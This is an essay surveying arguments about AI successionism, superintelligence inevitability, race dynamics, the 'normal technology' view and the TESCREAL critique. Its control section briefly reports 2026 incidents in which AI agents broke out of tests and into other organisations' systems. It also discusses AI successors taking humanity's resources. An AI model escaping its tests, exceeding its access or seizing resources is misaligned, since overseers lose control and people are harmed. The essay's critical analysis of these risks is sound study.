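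Another objection is that a right to defend one's own place would be self-defeating. If people need no further justification for keeping the future for themselves, AI companies need none for continuing their work, and machines need none for taking the universe. The objection refutes a right to take whatever one wants, but not a right to keep one's life and a fair share of resources, which machines could also have.

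Loyalty to other humans also has limits. Some people say they feel no closer to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to the AIs of that time, and it is hard to prove them wrong. Most people care much more about their own children and grandchildren than about distant descendants. That loyalty is enough to justify protecting people alive now and the families they want, but it doesn't show that humans must rule forever.

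### Whether the successors' lives would be better

The second premise is true only if machines can be conscious. Shiller gives a brief reason to think they can. If engineers can build artificial parts that do what neurons do, they can combine them into a creature that behaves as we do for similar reasons. We would then have much the same grounds for believing that it has experiences as we have for believing that animals do. He admits that this is open to debate, and calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know.

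A successionist could answer that the gamble is worth taking anyway. Let *p* be the probability that machines are conscious, and let *v* be the value that conscious machines would get from the resources one human uses, where a human life counts as 1. Replacement then has the higher expected value if

p × v > 1

A probability above 10% is enough if machines would get ten times as much value as we do, or one chance in a million if they would get a million times as much.

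We should be suspicious of the second figure, because anyone can justify almost any gamble by imagining a large enough prize. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting, which would give people time to find out whether machines are conscious before risking extinction, which can't be undone. As Bostrom showed in his argument about settling the stars, people who care about the very long term have little reason to hurry.

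In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future not shaped by detailed human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile, even if the minds in it were conscious. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all our values, but without our dislike of repetition, might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another might repeatedly feel that it had made a great discovery without discovering anything.

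The underlying claim is that some values can't make up for the loss of others. Suppose a good life has ten ingredients, and designers have a 90% chance of getting each one right. If the ingredients add up, the successors will on average get 90% of what matters. If losing any one ingredient ruins the rest, they have only about a 35% chance of getting anything that matters (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

Human values have changed a great deal without becoming worthless, and Sutton notes that children always grow up with some values that seem strange to their parents. But those children inherit the same capacities for boredom, affection and pain. Machines will have these capacities only if someone or something puts them there, so the history of human values may not count against Yudkowsky. Today's AI systems learn about all three from human writing, but a system can describe boredom very well without ever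 feeling bored.

Critics tell a parable about the same danger. A woman is walking in a forest when a stranger offers her a better one. He can supply more of whatever she likes about it, such as the greenness or the birds, with plastic plants and drones. When she mentions the smells, the insects and the rustling of leaves, he promises improved versions of those too. She still prefers the real forest, so he calls her backward and accuses her of depriving future generations of "infinitely plantier plants". She can't list everything she values in a forest, so a replacement built from her list would probably leave something out, and love and happiness are even harder to specify.

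Defenders of succession reply that the stranger's offer of a plastic forest is too easy to refuse. They imagine instead a forest of climbable trees as tall as redwoods, some bearing peaches and others walnuts, with glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night and no mosquitoes. They add that loggers have already cut down most of America's old forests, so the forest she is defending may be a poor copy of what stood there before.

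These are good answers to anyone who thinks that forests, or minds, can't be improved. They justify planting the new forest somewhere, but not clearing all the others to make room for it, especially before anyone has walked in it. The person who proposed the redwood-sized trees said so too.

Shiller considers two further objections to the second premise. Some people think our imperfections give life depth, much as Agar thought chess is worth playing because it is hard. Shiller answers that designers could give machines whatever imperfections are good for them, and that we are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery already. Others would rather cure humanity's faults than replace humanity. Shiller expects starting from scratch to be easier, since our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair. Both replies are plausible if designers have the control he assumes, but Yudkowsky doubts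 they would have it.

### Room for both

Even if machines could live much better lives, that would be a reason to replace humans only if the two could not coexist. Shiller points out that people need food and space, and that farming has taken over much of the Earth's land. These needs would conflict with those of machines on the same planet, but machines don't need to live here. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so machines elsewhere in the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving us the whole planet.

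Shiller himself allows for a "token number" of humans in small communities, for the sake of diversity. He thinks a few members are enough to keep whatever is valuable about preserving a species. That may be true of the species, but it leaves out what individual people want. And once he has allowed some humans to stay, the argument is about how much to give them, which Shulman and Bostrom's compromise with digital minds was meant to settle.

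Torres doubts that coexistence would last, because posthumans would find us useless and could put the resources we use to what they considered better purposes. Torres may well be right about what such beings would do, and the danger is a good reason for caution about creating them, but it does not give successionists a good reason to want replacement. Shiller expects the successors to be "deeply caring, loyal, respectful". Beings that would take the last sliver of sunlight from eight billion people are not the ones he had in mind. Only someone who wants to maximise total well-being regardless of the harm could still call them worthy.

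If machines are conscious, unlimited human control would be very hard to defend, because humans might make billions of them suffer, either from greed or because they didn't believe that machines could suffer. Our treatment of farm animals suggests that this could easily happen. But a just settlement could protect humans and machines from each other without giving either side power over everything.

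### The cost to people alive now

Shiller spends the most effort defending the fourth premise. He starts with a policy that warms the planet. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who later suffer from it would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made them worse off. Most people still think the policy is wrong. Shiller infers that we have duties about how good the future is, whoever lives in it. He then argues that we can't draw a clear line between a duty not to make the future worse and a duty to make it better, because there is no fixed future to compare with.

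One could instead require only that future people have decent lives. We would then have a duty not to leave them in misery, but no duty to create the happiest possible beings. Parents would be allowed to have a child who will probably have a good life, even if a machine could have a better one. Human lives can be good even if they are "quite suboptimal", as Shiller calls them.

The sacrifice probably wouldn't be small, either. Shiller suggests that the last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have their artificial descendants for company. Some people might be happy with that. Someone who has known an AI for years and finds it kinder and wiser than herself might choose it as her heir instead of having children. But many people want human children and grandchildren more than almost anything else, and for them the sacrifice would be enormous.

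Those people could prevent a voluntary extinction by continuing to have children. As the Hutterites showed, a small group with large families can grow very quickly. A thousand people whose numbers doubled every generation would become more than eight billion in 23 generations, ten generations sooner than everyone else would die out. Shiller rules out forcing them to stop, so on his terms humanity would disappear only if everyone agreed.

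A laboratory that released a superintelligence it could not control would be deciding for eight billion people without asking them, and most of them have never heard of successionism. Sutton is right that most people have no influence over nuclear weapons or national governments either, but that doesn't give the few people who build AI permission to make this decision for everyone else.

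## Disputes over inevitability and framing

People who build AI often say that the decision is out of their hands, because somebody will create superintelligence whatever they do. This argument conflates three claims. The possibility claim is that superintelligence can exist. The default claim is that people will probably build it if nobody acts to prevent it. The inevitability claim is that they will build it no matter what anyone does. A person can accept the default claim and reject the inevitability claim, just as a villager can believe that the river will flood her house unless somebody builds a wall and also believe that a wall could help.

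Chalmers claimed only that superhuman machine intelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, such as a law against the research. Aguirre, Yudkowsky and Soares hold the same view, since they would have no reason to call for a ban if they thought bans couldn't work. Vinge went further in 1993, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought automation gave armies and businesses such an advantage that a country that forbade it would only let someone else get it first. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue similarly in "The future of AI is already written", an essay quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change ourselves or wait for others to start it.

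Most proposals for protecting people depend only on the default claim. A pension from birth is worth planning if superhuman machines will probably arrive, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Renouncing superintelligence makes sense only if the inevitability claim is false. A slowdown could help even if superhuman machines are inevitable, as long as people can still delay their arrival.

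One can also accept only part of the default claim. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. Someone could expect AI to do most AI research one day and still doubt that this will happen within a few years.

### The case for inevitability

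The argument that nobody can stop superintelligence runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain enormous wealth and power.
3. Many companies and countries can try.
4. No agreement can restrain all of them, because each would gain by cheating and the others couldn't reliably catch it.
5. Therefore somebody will build it.

A government would benefit from winning the race to build superintelligence only if it could control the machine. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill its builders too, so a government convinced of this danger would have no reason to race, but one that expected to stay in control still would.

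Whether a ban would hold depends heavily on the number of competitors. Suppose each developer has a fixed chance every year of defying the ban, whatever the others do. With 20 developers and a 5% chance each, the odds that all of them comply for ten years are about one in 28,500. With three developers and a 1% chance each, the odds are 74%, but they fall to 5% over a century. Few organisations have enough chips to build the leading systems, so the argument for inevitability is fairly weak for the next decade but much stronger for the next century, unless enforcement improves.

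### Technologies that people have restrained

People don't build everything they can. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned cloning human beings, and nobody has credibly claimed to have done it, although Chinese scientists have since cloned monkeys. Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, has a similar history. When He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. That restraint may not last, since by late 2025 American start-ups had raised money to develop embryo editing.

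These cases show that people do not always use a technology once it becomes possible. They are weaker evidence that a ban on superintelligence would hold, because a country that bans cloning gives up very little money and no military power. Bans on cloning and embryo editing can also survive a violation. The three children born from He Jiankui's experiments pose no danger, whereas one uncontrolled superintelligence might endanger everyone. A cloned baby is also easy to identify as a violation, while AI improves in small, useful steps, so developers can always argue that the next one is still safe. AI is easier to police in one respect, because a clinic can edit an embryo in a small room, while a giant data centre is hard to hide.

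Nuclear weapons are a closer match to superintelligence, since they bring great military power. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections and American promises to defend allies limited their spread. So governments can restrict even a very valuable weapon. But five countries already had nuclear weapons when the treaty opened for signature, and a treaty made after five countries had built superintelligence would probably be too late.

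In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. The same month, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly commentary on AI. All three evidently think the pace of AI can be controlled. But neither the appeal nor the bill is binding, and the pauses that companies made in 2026 applied only to their own work.

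### How belief in inevitability can fulfil itself

Suppose a laboratory values a world without superintelligence at 100. Building it first is worth only 60, because the prize comes with a serious risk of disaster, and letting a rival build it first is worth 20. If *q* is the chance that a rival will go ahead, holding back is worth

100 × (1 − q) + 20 × q = 100 − 80q

This is less than 60 whenever *q* is above 50%. Every laboratory in the example would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. But they will all race if they all think a rival will probably go ahead, and they will all hold back if they all expect restraint, so whichever prediction they share will come true.

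OpenAI's history fits this pattern. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Some of its staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Altman may have been right that Google would not stop, but any agreement to stop now has to include at least three more companies.

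In the subtitle of *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses today's tech "prophets" of pushing a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. A company that persuades people of this has an excuse to keep building superintelligence and can argue that the work should be left to it.

Telling laboratories to be more trusting would not be enough to break the cycle. In the example, a laboratory that holds back while its rivals continue ends up with 20, the worst outcome, so it needs evidence that they have stopped. Inspections provide that evidence and would change what laboratories do even if nobody's values changed.

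### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate species on its way to superintelligence. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, transformative technologies that they also consider normal. They also reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology determines how society will use it.

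Their argument depends on separating the invention of a capability from its adoption. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan gives an example for each stage in between:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Large language models |
| Development of a product | A code editor that uses AI |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation |

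Each stage has its own limit on speed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, nearly a year after the first ones came out. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the high cost of this is well known. Narayanan and Kapoor think society will have many opportunities to shape AI's effects, because AI does good or harm when people deploy it. In Mounk's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said the large effects would take decades, not months or years.

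This argument is convincing for hospitals and airports but less so for AI research, where the companies that invent a tool are also the first to use it. By 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a self-improving AI would still face external bottlenecks that it couldn't remove by improving its own design. That may well keep superintelligence from transforming the economy overnight, but it doesn't show that capabilities inside a laboratory will improve slowly.

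Narayanan and Kapoor also think superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, partly because human ability depends on tools as well as brains, and better AI gives people better tools. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections. Alexander replied that human brains evolved on the savanna, where nobody needed to forecast elections, so there is no reason to think they are the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that he has missed their point about tools, and that simple software already lets experts extract nearly all the useful information in the data. Their answer is plausible for elections, where luck and poor polling limit everyone, but harder to extend to engineering or military planning, where there may be much more left to discover.

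### Control, and the events of 2026

Alignment means giving an AI the right goals, while control means limiting what it can do whatever its goals are. A bank limits how much money each cashier can move, requires a second signature on large payments and audits the books, so it doesn't have to know that every cashier is honest. Narayanan and Kapoor think similar methods can keep AI under control without any scientific breakthrough, and write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

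The incidents of 2026, when AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems, count against that last remark, because the companies involved had more expertise than almost anyone and still failed repeatedly. Better precautions might have stopped the agents, so the incidents don't show that control is impossible. A bank's safeguards also depend on the cashiers not being much cleverer than the auditors.

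The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that adoption will be slow, that control is sufficient, and that society shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the last claim by arguing that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity would have been futile. This is fair about detailed forecasts, but treaties and pension systems can take decades to establish, so a society that waits until it can see superintelligence coming may not have time to build them.

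Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main thesis as AI has improved. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from May 2026 that questions whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, and one from June on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. In August they argued from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

They have nevertheless become less dismissive of self-improvement. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference to take it seriously. He said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement, though he denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Stating what would make the framework fail is an improvement,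 because it gives critics something to look for. He also concedes that the dispute with people who expect an intelligence explosion depends on evidence that could still arrive.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* is a forum post about whether "normal" is the right word for a future Narayanan has described, in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. The question matters for protecting people because a slow change can have the same result as a fast one. If companies and governments handed their decisions to AI over forty uneventful years, people would have more chances to object, but they might still gradually lose power, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

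### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres object to the whole tradition that produced these debates. In 2023 they proposed the acronym TESCREAL for what they see as one bundle of beliefs:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism
- singularitarianism
- modern cosmism, which looks forward to intelligent life spreading through the universe
- the rationalist community, which grew up around sites such as LessWrong
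- effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good
- longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future

In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres ask why building AGI became an unquestioned goal. They argue that the values behind this goal come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that attitudes such as racism and contempt for disabled people have survived with those values.

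There is some evidence connecting transhumanism to eugenics. Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk mentions the worry that "dysgenic" pressures will lead less intelligent people to have more children, although he expected other developments to make this irrelevant. In 1996 he had sent the Extropians a racist message about black people's intelligence, for which he apologised in 2023. Transhumanists today generally want parents to choose for themselves, whereas eugenic governments sterilised people by force. That difference is important, but a movement that prizes IQ so highly may still not respect people who have less of it.

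The movements also share people and money. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, donated to MIRI, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres therefore argues that AI's boosters and doomers have common origins, although they now oppose each other.

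Gebru and Torres also complain that visions of utopia and extinction draw attention away from present harms. In 2023 *Time* reported that a contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to read descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim about distraction in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, and found that reading about existential risk did not make them less worried about AI's immediate harms. The experiments measured public opinion, so they do not rule out that research money or politicians' time could go to the wrong problems. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic policies but not laws against current harms such as deepfakes.

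In *Against Contractionism*, published in Mindplex Magazine, the futurist David Wood accuses the critics of using guilt by association. Some Christians deny evolution, he writes, but it would be wrong to conclude that all Christians do. He calls himself a transhumanist and a singularitarian, but he rejects longtermism, says he cares about people alive today, and opposes successionism. In another article for the magazine, he describes himself as a "Singularity Activist" and criticises fatalists, who think that humans have no business interfering with the next step in cosmic evolution. Others say the acronym groups together people who have little to do with one another. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist.

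Wood is right that nobody can infer one transhumanist's opinions from another's. The Extropians were libertarians, for example, while Hughes supports regulation. But his objection doesn't rebut the evidence about money, because a small group of donors can influence which machines get built even if the people they fund disagree about almost everything.

The origin of an idea does not tell us whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation while studying heredity, and correlation is valid whatever one thinks of his politics. If every believer in superintelligence were a eugenicist, machines would be no less likely to surpass us. An idea's history is more relevant to the values people attach to it. Anyone who plans to fill the future with "better" minds should have to explain what makes them better and who decided.

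One of Gebru and Torres's arguments doesn't depend on history. According to the abstract on the Center for Genetics and Society's site, they hold that engineers can test the safety of a system built for a specific task but cannot adequately do so for an undefined system such as AGI. Testers can still check a general system for particular dangers, but they can't list everything it might do. That is a good reason for caution, and many of the people Gebru and Torres criticise would agree.

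### Prophecies and comforting stories

Scholars of religion have noticed that predictions of the singularity resemble prophecies. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian authors who expected God to end a corrupt world. Both groups feel trapped in the present world, await a perfect new one and hope to enter it in purified bodies, which for the technologists are uploads. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) similarly describes a "techno-utopian dream" in which technology repairs the world, extends life and frees the mind from its body.

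Predictions of a singularity do resemble religious prophecy, but they could still be correct. A physicist who warned in 1940 of a weapon that could burn a city in a flash would also have sounded like a prophet. Still, the comparison is a reason to give little weight to how many people believe in a singularity, since people have often believed in a coming paradise or apocalypse without good evidence. It is also a reason to ask whether believers would accept that they were wrong. Vinge's prediction passes that test because he gave dates that readers can check.

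In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) tries to explain why successionist ideas spread, whether or not they are true. He starts from the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. Someone who builds AI may think of herself as a good person but know the arguments that her work is dangerous. Human obsolescence is a sad prospect and extinction a worse one. She may also want to be on the winning side of history, and she has learned that technological progress usually makes life better. A story in which AI is humanity's worthy heir relieves all this discomfort, because it makes her a hero and her work part of a good future. Kulveit thinks people assemble such stories from existing material, including the idea of machines as our children and the claim that succession is inevitable.

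This is a plausible account of why the story would appeal to people in AI companies, though Kulveit offers no experiment or survey showing how many of them believe it for that reason. Readers have objected that this kind of account could be used to explain away almost any belief. For example, fear of AI may attract people who enjoy knowing a terrible secret, and *AI is not normal technology*, an essay against Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. None of these explanations shows that a belief is false. Kulveit says he thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he leaves the arguments against it to an appendix.

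### Which humans need protecting

Much of this literature treats humanity as one side in a contest with machines, although people don't share power or wealth equally. The poorest half of the world's population owns about 2% of the world's wealth. If humans kept 5% of all wealth in a machine economy and divided it as they do now, the poorest half would own about 0.1% of the total.

Keeping humans "in control" could likewise mean that a few executives or generals control the machines. A garment worker in Dhaka who loses her job to a robot is no better off because a person owns it. She has no vote in the countries where most of the leading AI companies are based, so even a democratic decision there could ignore her. Gebru and Torres's concern about who benefits matters most in cases like hers, whether or not one accepts their acronym.

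The proposals differ greatly in what they would do for her. Yudkowsky's Sysop would offer her the same share of the solar system as a billionaire. Moravec's American pension would leave her out. A dividend on existing shares would give her nothing, because she owns none. A treaty that prevented superintelligence would spare her from competing with it, but not with the sewing robots.
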